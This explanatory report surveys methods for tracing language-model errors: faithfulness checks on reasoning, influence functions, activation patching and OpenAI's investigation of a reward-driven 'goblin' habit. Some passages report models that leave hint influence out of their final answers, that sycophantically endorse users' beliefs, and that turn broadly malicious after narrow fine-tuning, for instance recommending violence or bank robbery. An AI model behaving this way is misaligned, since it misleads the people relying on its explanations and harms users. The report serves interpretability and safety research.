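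A model's answer can change by chance when words are added to the input. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a small model judges whether people who describe a quarrel online were in the wrong, with and without an added sentence in which an expert sides with the poster. The experiment randomly samples one response to each version, so some answers would probably have changed even without the added sentence.

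Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models admitted relying on a hint less than 20 percent of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). The figures in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) look very different. It examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open model:

| Where the hint is mentioned | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
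| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning therefore mentioned the hint in about 88 percent of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 33 percent. Anyone debugging such a model should read the reasoning as well as the answer's explanation.

The difference between 20 and 88 percent doesn't show that models have become more honest, because the experiments used different models and hints, and the second counted keywords. The sentence "the professor suggests C, but I should check" mentions the hint without stating that it decided the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses an automatic judge instructed to determine whether the hint shaped the answer, served only as a check on an answer already reached, came up but didn't prevail, or never came up.

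Such judgements are unreliable as well. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic judge rated 69.7 percent of the reasoning as faithful, and another method rated 82.6 percent of it as faithful. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with users, the two differed by 43 percentage points. The ranking of the models stayed about the same, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages.

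### Why written reasoning is still worth reading

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a person thinking aloud, which often gives some insight into how they reached an answer. A chain of thought is in ordinary language, so people can read it without having to interpret scores or activations. It can also mention something in the prompt that nobody had suspected. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, attribution scores helped people least when they did not already suspect the cause.

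Written reasoning can also carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates the hint's effect through the written reasoning from the effect that bypasses it, and finds that a significant part passes through the reasoning even when the text never mentions the hint. The paper also reports that models were more likely to mention the hint at least once when more responses were sampled. This is weaker evidence, because if each response independently had a 20 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of eight would mention it 83 percent of the time. The judge used to detect mentions was also poor, with 36 percent precision and 31 percent recall.

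Suppose the company asks a language model to sort its messages, and a colleague's note above "The parcel came broken" reads "probably not a complaint". The model answers "other" and reasons that the customer hasn't asked for anything. That reason is true and may have led to the answer, but the model might have reasoned differently without the note. The company can test this by running the message 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, then comparing how often the model answers "other".

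## Tracing an error to training data or a training reward

Once the company knows that the word "Thanks" led its classifier to file "Thanks for nothing, the parcel came broken" under "other", it can look for the training messages that caused it to associate the word with that label. *Training data attribution* methods do this by scoring every training example's contribution to a particular output.

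### What if one example had been missing?

Suppose the company has 20,000 training messages. It could remove one, retrain the classifier and check whether the complaint now gets the right label. This is the *leave-one-out* test, and running it for every message would require training the classifier 20,000 times. An *influence function* estimates the result from the existing model, without retraining. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

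Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive it as follows. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z when the model's weights are θ. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now let one example z count slightly more or less than the others, by an amount ε. Training then minimises

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

If ε is −1/n, the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which is the same as removing it.

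At a minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. When ε changes a little, the weights have to shift so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε gives the size of the shift:

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. The Hessian describes the loss's *curvature*, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move.

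The last step is to work out what this shift does to the output under investigation, z′, which researchers call the *query*. Multiplying the shift by the query's gradient and setting ε to −1/n gives

change in the loss on z′ ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here the query is the broken-parcel message with the wrong label "other". A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on that wrong answer and make it less likely, so z supported the error. The score is high if z pushes the weights strongly in some direction, the weights can move easily in that direction, and the output depends on that movement.

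A model with two weights shows why the curvature matters. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), example A's is (4, 0) and example B's is (0, 2). The dot product with the query's gradient is 4 for A and 2 for B, so A looks twice as influential. But if the curvature is 8 for the first weight and 1 for the second, dividing by the curvature gives A a score of 4/8 = 0.5 and B a score of 2/1 = 2, so B is four times as influential as A.

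A has a larger gradient than B, but it acts on the first weight, which the rest of the training data tightly constrains. With 1,000 training examples, removing A would move that weight by about 0.0005, while removing B would move the second weight by about 0.002.

Many researchers also scale all gradients to the same length, because otherwise a few examples with very large gradients would top every list. In the version that Sindlinger and colleagues use, plain gradient similarity would give A and B the same score, 0.71. With the curvature correction, A would score 0.33 and B 0.94.

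### The assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Developers tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradient isn't zero. The loss can also be flat in some directions, which would mean dividing by zero, or curve downwards in others, which would reverse the sign of the score.

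The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a small positive number to the curvature, but the score can then depend more on the damping than on the data. If the second weight in the example had a curvature of 0.001, B would score 2,000 without damping and about 20 with damping of 0.1.

The correction also slightly changes what the formula estimates. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, interpret the corrected formula as a measure of how the trained model would respond if a training sentence were given more weight, not as a direct prediction of the effect of retraining without that sentence.

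Even a perfect answer to the leave-one-out question might not help much. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models. The effect of removing one message among 20,000 may be smaller than the difference between two such runs. If 400 polite notes taught the classifier the same thing, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, although removing all 400 might correct the error. Deleting only "Thanks" or only "cheers" from a message that contained both had the same problem.

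### Three approximations

The smaller of the two models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained has 125 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries. Nobody can compute or invert a table of that size. They therefore compressed the gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve how similar the gradients are to each other, and tested three substitutes for the Hessian:

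- *GradSim* ignores curvature and compares the gradients directly. It is the cheapest.
- *TrackStar* measures how large the gradients of the training examples and queries typically are in each direction. It then gives less weight to directions in which they are usually large, since a similarity there says little about a particular example.
- *K-FAC* approximates the curvature itself, one layer at a time, from two much smaller tables. One describes the layer's inputs and the other describes the gradients at its outputs.

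A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 5.6 trillion entries. The two small tables that K-FAC uses instead have 10 million between them. K-FAC assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output gradients, and that different layers don't interact. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects part of the error from the independence assumption, but in a smaller test it raised average precision only from 55.9 to 56.1 percent.

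### Why matching words is hard to beat

The standard baseline is *BM25*, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words, and doesn't use the language model. Yet Chang and colleagues, who introduced TrackStar in 2025, found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving the training examples that state a given fact.

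A document that states a fact isn't necessarily the one the model learned it from, so a fairer test would measure the document's effect on the model. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) took the passage each method ranked highest for a sentence the model had written. They trained the model on that passage for one more step and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. On encyclopaedia text, it changed by an average of 159 percent with BM25's top-ranked passage, 3.9 percent with TrackStar's and 1.6 percent with a random passage.

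This test probably overstates how well BM25 works, because another training step on a passage with the same words will make those words more likely whether or not the passage mattered in the original training. Berdoz and colleagues also left out the part of TrackStar that adapts to the queries.

Their own method, DABGO, trains one copy of the model slightly towards the generated sentence and another slightly away from it, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the copies. DABGO's top passage changed the sentence's probability by 134 percent, less than BM25's, but its top three together changed it by more. The researchers also removed each method's top passages and retrained from scratch. Removing DABGO's passages raised the loss most, but this test covered only four sentences, all from a model trained on literature.

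Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that gradient methods do badly on facts partly because their accuracy falls when many differently worded documents teach the same fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When each fact appeared in one document, a gradient method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents. When each appeared in 50 differently worded documents, it found less than 10 percent. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 percent. When they added irrelevant documents that copied the format of the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. BM25 did well in every test, though the invented names made its task easy.

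The problem comes from the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain. Other things being equal, a token with a probability of 99 percent contributes one-fiftieth as much as one with a probability of 50 percent. If the model has learned a fact well, it probably predicts the token that states the fact with near certainty, so the document's score comes mostly from its many irrelevant tokens.

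Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with −log(p / (1 − p)), whose gradient lacks this factor, and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one test with plain gradient comparison, the original method found 1 percent of the right documents. Averaging only the top scores raised this to 30 percent, changing the loss alone raised it to 35 percent, and doing both raised it to 100 percent. On an existing benchmark, changing the loss improved three methods' results in retraining tests by up to 4.9 times. So at least part of BM25's advantage comes from a correctable flaw in how people compute gradient scores.

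For now, the answer depends heavily on the choice of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately well between methods that used the same kind of information, but poorly between methods that used different kinds. If the company ran one method of each kind, it could easily get four different lists of suspect messages.

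### Training with and without the responsible data

Researchers can check whether the top-ranked examples are the right ones only in cases where the responsible data is known. Sindlinger and colleagues created such cases in November 2026. They chose a property, such as a point of grammar, and used a filter to split the training text into sentences with and without it. They then trained one model on all the text and another only on the sentences without the property.

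They tested both models on minimal pairs and kept the pairs that only the full model got right. The full model presumably got these right because of the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

They studied four grammatical phenomena:

- Quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- Reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself".
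- The order of words in questions, as in "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?".
- Words that need a negation or something similar, as in "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore".

The models had the GPT-2 design and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each pair, the researchers calculated every training sentence's influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. They ranked 5 million training sentences by this difference and counted how many of the top ten had the property. These are the results for the largest training set:

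| Phenomenon | Full model's accuracy | Filtered model's accuracy | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words needing a negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question order | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

The last three columns give the share of top-ten sentences that had the property. K-FAC did best on all four phenomena. Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently the weakest, but it did much better than TrackStar on question order. BM25 scored 100 percent on reflexives and did about as well as K-FAC on question order, but it did worse than the best influence method on the other two phenomena.

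Some of these figures are rough. Only 33 pairs met the conditions for words that need a negation. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for question order had a precision and recall of only 62 percent, so it may have included some sentences that didn't match and missed some that did.

The researchers also tested facts, such as which country (Poland) has Warsaw as its capital. The two names in each fact appeared together in at least ten training sentences. The researchers counted a model as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. For each fact the full model knew, they removed every training sentence that mentioned both names and, for rarer names, sentences that mentioned only one.

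Filtering had surprisingly little effect. A model trained on Wikipedia learned 20.5 percent of the 3,221 facts it could have learned, and one trained on the filtered version still learned 17.3 percent. On the larger, more varied corpus, the share fell from 18.8 to 15.1 percent. Attribution also worked less well for facts than for most of the grammar. At best, both names appeared in 26 percent of the top ten sentences for Wikipedia and 35 percent for the other corpus. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind.

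BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, which seems to contradict the earlier finding. This happened because the subtraction cancels the score from words that the correct and incorrect versions share. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 scores a sentence about France about the same whether or not it mentions Paris. When the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version alone, BM25 improved substantially.

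For reflexives and words that need a negation, however, the influence methods worked well only with the subtraction. Someone debugging a language model should therefore compare the wrong answer with the answer they wanted, not just look for what supported the wrong one.

The facts in this test may not be a reliable standard. On Wikipedia, only the full model got 261 of the facts right, but only the filtered model got another 158 right. Removing sentences about a fact can't teach a model that fact, so those 158 must have another cause. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing "Warsaw" also removed a competing wrong answer to questions about other capitals. The researchers also trained each model only once, with the data in a different order. Similar effects may explain why the filtered model got some of the 261 facts wrong. If so, the removed sentences weren't responsible for those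 errors, and an attribution method would be right not to rank them highly.

### When the wrong sentences turn out to matter

Many sentences that counted as misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself". For facts, 66 percent of the top ten sentences from K-FAC on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names. Others stated the same relation about something else, such as the capital of a different country.

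Not all of these were plausible causes. About 22 percent were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

Dai and colleagues tested whether such indirect evidence matters for 15 grammatical phenomena in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they set aside every sentence that contained it and ranked the others by influence. They then removed the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, and retrained the model from scratch. As a control, they removed random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words.

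Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 phenomena and in all five trained models. The extra loss averaged 3 to 44 percentage points across phenomena, with a median of about 12. This extra loss also exceeded the loss from removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points.

So a sentence can be a cause without containing the property in question, and the percentages in the table above probably understate how often influence functions find something relevant. But Dai and colleagues removed tens of thousands of sentences at a time and ranked them using hundreds of minimal pairs at once. Their result is good evidence that the ranking works for large groups of sentences, but it doesn't show that the top-ranked sentence for a single wrong answer caused that answer.

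The company should therefore treat the highest-ranked messages as possible causes. Reading them might show that some have the wrong label, or that nearly all are sincere thanks. If the company then wants to delete or rewrite them, it should do so as a group and retrain the model.

### Attributing to a concept

A single output contains more than the behaviour someone wants to explain. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on partly malicious opinions and asked it how to take revenge on someone. Its answer recommended violence but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples that the researchers grouped under legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences.

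Their alternative looks for examples that strengthened a concept inside the model. The concept is a direction v in the activations of one layer, which might come from a linear probe or from one latent of a sparse autoencoder. Its strength on a prompt x is v · a(x), where a(x) stands for the layer's activations. The gradient of this number replaces the gradient of the query's loss:

score(z) = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

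The minus sign is needed because the aim is now to find examples that raise an activation instead of examples that lower a loss. With a direction for "evil", the top topics for the revenge answer included slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality.

To check that such examples matter, Kowal and colleagues used four fine-tuning datasets: malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Half the examples in each dataset were sound. Training on narrow faults like these can make a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The team ranked the examples, removed the most influential, retrained the model, and had a language model rate the retrained model for evil on a scale from 0 to 100. On all four datasets, removing the examples picked by Concept Influence lowered the rating more than removing those picked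 by ordinary influence functions.

They also trained models on only the most influential examples. For the insecure code, training on the full dataset produced a rating of about 1, while training on a selected subset produced a rating roughly ten times higher. A small part of the data therefore caused most of the harm, and the rest diluted its effect.

Concept Influence takes as long as the ordinary method, about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. A simpler version leaves out the curvature and the gradients and scores each example by v · a(z), which measures how strongly the concept is present in the example itself. This took 57 seconds and worked well on opinions and medical advice, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics, probably because a wrong calculation doesn't look evil even if training on it has bad effects.

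In a test on real conversations between people and assistants, the simple version did best. Fine-tuning on all the data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the safest 5 percent, as ranked by the simple score, gave the same instruction-following score with an evil rating of 0.8. Most harmful messages in that dataset were openly toxic, so there was less need to estimate their effect on the weights.

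All these versions require someone to choose the concept in advance, so the company would already have to suspect politeness. A probe trained to detect politeness might also respond to something else, such as short messages, and the list of influential examples would then explain that instead of politeness.

### Tracing a habit to a reward: the goblins

In reinforcement learning, an error may not come from a faulty example, because the model generates its own outputs and the reward determines which of them become more likely. When OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins, as described at the start of this report, it relied on comparing groups of outputs. OpenAI doesn't mention influence functions in its account.

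OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and the company was checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

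The words became more common still with GPT-5.4. Gizmodo reports that some users saw "goblin" in almost every conversation. OpenAI then broke the mentions down by the personality users had selected and found that the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5 percent of responses contained the rest, so the rate per response was about 78 times higher with the Nerdy personality than without it.

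That is a very clear error slice, but it doesn't show that training caused the error. The Nerdy personality also had its own system prompt, which instructed the model to use playful language and enjoy the world's strangeness. That prompt might make a model mention goblins more often even if no reward had ever favoured them. OpenAI accepts that the prompt was part of the explanation.

OpenAI then tested the reward by comparing reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with either word higher, doing so in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the difference.

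This is direct evidence that training encouraged the model to mention goblins. It doesn't show that the word itself raised the reward, because outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and rescoring the output would show whether the word or the playful style was responsible. The model would learn to mention goblins in either case, but a developer who wanted to keep the playful style would need to know which one raised the reward.

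OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why goblins appeared without the prompt. It found that the rate of goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from responses with the prompt to those without it, which is plausible because the same weights produce both. But something else in training could have raised both rates, and OpenAI doesn't report a comparison run without the reward, which could rule this out.

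OpenAI also identified a way the habit could grow from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which these examples made the next model mention goblins even more, but this is an inference, because OpenAI reports no measurement of the examples' effect.

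Mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. The drop is consistent with the diagnosis but does not by itself confirm it. If everyone who had used that personality switched to the others, mentions would fall by about 66 percent whatever had caused the habit.

GPT-5.5 provides better evidence because it never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The Nerdy prompt can't have caused that directly, so the habit was very probably in the weights by then. It could have got there through the reward, the reused outputs or both.

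OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models stop mentioning goblins, we won't know which change was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have to train one model with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered. This would be a far more expensive version of the comparison Sindlinger and colleagues made with GPT-2.

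## Locating the cause of an error inside the network

The company now knows that "Thanks" misled its classifier, and it has a list of training messages that may be responsible. It could also ask which parts of the network carried the effect from the word to the label. Researchers investigate this by changing activations while the network runs and observing the output.

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an *MLP*, which processes the information at each token separately. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token. The heads and the MLP add their results to these numbers, and the next layer takes the updated list as its input.

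### Activation patching

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. In the *clean run*, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a program saves its activations.
2. In the *corrupted run*, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the program records the output.
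3. In the *patched run*, the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but the program overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. Later layers then compute as usual from the altered activation.

If the model now favours "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

To measure the effect, researchers usually compare *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before the software converts them into probabilities. They take the gap between the right answer's logit and the wrong answer's, and calculate

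share restored = (patched gap − corrupted gap) / (clean gap − corrupted gap)

Suppose the gap is 4 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 3 after the patch. The patch restores (3 + 1) / (4 + 1), or 80 percent, of the effect.

An early MLP might supply the city and a later attention head might copy it to the end of the sentence. Patching either could restore 80 percent, because both lie on the same path, so the figure doesn't measure a component's share of the computation.

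Using probabilities instead of logits can hide components that work against the right answer, which may be the ones that someone debugging a model wants to find. Zhang and Nanda studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". In their corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 3 percent, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. They found both of the heads known to push against the right name when they measured the logit gap, but only one when they measured probability.

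For the clean run, the company needs a similar message that the complaints classifier labels correctly. Suppose it labels "All for nothing, the parcel came broken" as a complaint. This message differs from the failing one only in its first word, so the company can copy activations from the clean run into the failing run, position by position, and look for those that restore the "complaint" label.

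### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Copying a working activation into the failing run tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to restore the right answer. One can also copy a failing activation into the working run, which tests whether the activation it replaces was *necessary* for the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two tests can find different components.

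Suppose the classifier answers "complaint" when a component C is active, and C depends on two earlier components, A and B.

| How C depends on A and B | Copy A alone from the working run into the failing run | Copy A alone from the failing run into the working run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Restores the answer | No effect |
| Both must be active | No effect | Breaks the answer |

An engineer who tested in only one direction could therefore conclude that A does not contribute to the answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting the models that score outputs in reinforcement learning, offers both tests. It uses the preferred answer in a pair as the clean input and the other as the corrupted input.

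Real networks contain arrangements close to the "either is enough" case. Some attention heads do little until another head stops working, and then partly take over its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that normally adds 10 to the right answer's logit would seem to add only 3 when tested by removing it.

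Ablation needs no second prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists the usual replacements for an activation: zeros, its average, random values or its value on some other input. An ablation removes everything the activation carried. If zeroing a component ruins the answer about the Colosseum, the component may have been involved in recalling the city or just in processing English. Zeros may also be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.

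### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known early use of patching on language models is *causal tracing*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model would usually no longer answer "Seattle". They then restored the original activations at one token and one layer at a time.

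They did this for 1,000 facts with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points, or nearly half. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there brought back only 1.6.

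Activations just before the answer also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model computes its answer from them. The new finding was the effect at the subject's name. Meng and colleagues then restored an early activation but kept the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. In the lowest layers, the restoration no longer had an effect, so its original effect must have worked through the MLPs.

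"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing and concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes its name. It tested this by changing the weights of one such MLP so that, for example, the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. The edits generally worked, but later research found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed.

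### What the choice of corruption changes

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts, but instead of adding noise, they swapped one subject for another, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The clear peak in the middle layers nearly disappeared. Depending on how many layers they restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

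One reason may be that noise damages the network's normal operation as well as removing the fact. In the sentence about John and Mary, certain heads copy the name they attend to. These heads put 58 percent of their attention on Mary in clean sentences, but after noise was added to the second "John", they put 26 percent on Mary and 21 percent on John. When Zhang and Nanda restored a group of heads that largely determine what these name-copying heads do, they recovered the full logit gap after swapping names, but only about half of it after adding noise.

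They recommend swapping where possible, though they don't dismiss results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave the sharper peak. They also found that restoring several neighbouring layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did for MLPs, typically produced a peak at least 20 percent higher than the sum of the layers' separate effects. A sharp peak from such a test therefore reflects the combined effect of a group of layers and shouldn't be attributed to the middle one.

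The choice of swap also determines what patching can find, because it reveals only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give these examples for "The Colosseum is in":

| Difference between the prompts | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| The same sentence in Italian | The language of the prompt |
| "The Louvre is in" | The landmark and the facts about it |
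| "in the city of" or "in the country of" | Which fact about the landmark the prompt requests |

The company's pair, "Thanks for nothing" and "All for nothing", can show which components respond to the polite word, but not which ones detect that the parcel is broken, because those components receive much the same information in both runs. If the bug is that they respond too weakly, the company needs another pair, such as "the parcel came broken" and "the parcel came early".

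### Estimating all the effects at once

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, has 2.7 billion places to patch for a 1,024-token prompt if each MLP unit at each token counts as one place. Patching them all at 1,000 runs a second would take about a month.

*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. It multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used a version of this at OpenAI to find the latents behind unwanted answers. Their sparse autoencoder had about two million latents. The estimate for one latent at one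 token is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the list of activations at that token, in a middle layer.
- ā is the average of these activations over a large set of prompts.
- d is the direction in the activations that belongs to the latent.
- g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to a, where L is low if the model gives the answer under investigation a high probability.
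- δ is the estimated rise in L if the activation along d fell back to its average.

Suppose the gradient along the latent's direction is −0.4, the activation along it is 3 and the average is 0.5. Then δ = 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, so removing the latent would raise the loss by about 1.0. If L is the negative natural logarithm of the answer's probability, the answer would become about 2.7 times less likely.

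A high score requires both a steep gradient and an unusual activation. A latent that could strongly promote the answer but is at its average level on this prompt scores 0. The estimate is therefore better for explaining an answer than the gradient alone, which finds latents that could have produced it.

The formula assumes that the gradient stays about the same while the activation moves from 3 to 0.5. This assumption fails if the output has levelled off, and the estimate can then be close to zero for an important latent, just as gradient scores were for "Thanks" and "cheers". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to average the gradient over several points between the two activations, as integrated gradients does for input words.

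Kramár and colleagues found a second way to miss important components. A component can push the output up directly and down through later layers. If these effects are +1.00 and −0.90, the true total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent would make it −0.99 and reduce the estimated total to 0.01. To reduce this problem, they repeat the calculation while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time.

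Researchers check the components with the largest estimated effects by exact patching. This removes false alarms but misses components whose estimated effects were wrongly close to zero. To look for those, they patch random groups of the remaining components.

Checking only the largest estimated effects may not be the best way to reduce error, because they aren't necessarily the least accurate. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error in a small example with GPT-2. They also found that the errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign. Their method measures a small sample of components exactly, adds the sample's median error to all the unchecked estimates, and uses the remaining exact measurements to check the largest estimates.

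With 256 exact measurements per layer on Gemma-2-9B, the correction lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same time to check the largest estimates. But both methods found nearly all of the ten most important components, so someone who only wants a shortlist of components to investigate can probably skip the correction.

### From bad advice to malicious answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied their estimate to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow fault. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes one example, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to give wrong advice on car maintenance. The model listed "Rob a bank" first when a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly.

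Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account of that research in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent towards people or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Misalignment appeared after training on bad advice about health, law and several other subjects, and subtly wrong advice produced slightly more of it than absurd advice.

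Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning to find the latents responsible for its misalignment. Out of 2.1 million latents, they took the 1,000 whose activations had risen most and tested each by *steering*. They added a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations at every token, then graded the model's new answers. Subtracting the direction instead suppresses the latent. They found ten latents that strongly controlled misalignment, including one they named "toxic persona", which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters.

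This approach needs two closely related models, and selecting latents by activation difference can pick the wrong ones. Suppose fine-tuning raises latent A's activation by 5 and latent B's by 1. If the gradient of the loss on a malicious answer is 0 with respect to A and −0.6 with respect to B, only B's change makes that answer more likely, but A would still rank first.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore calculated δ for good and bad answers from the same model to the same prompt, and subtracted the good answer's δ from the bad answer's. They took the activations from the prompt alone, so only the gradients differed between the two answers. In the example above, the bad answer had a gradient of −0.4 and a δ of 1.0. If the good answer's gradient along the same latent is 0.1, its δ is −0.25, and the difference is 1.25. For latents that make both answers more likely, perhaps because they promote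 fluent English, the two δs largely cancel out.

### One latent behind two kinds of bad answer

Their first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers from it, averaged the differences and kept the 100 highest-scoring latents. The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For this model, they used 148 pairs and again kept the top 100 latents.

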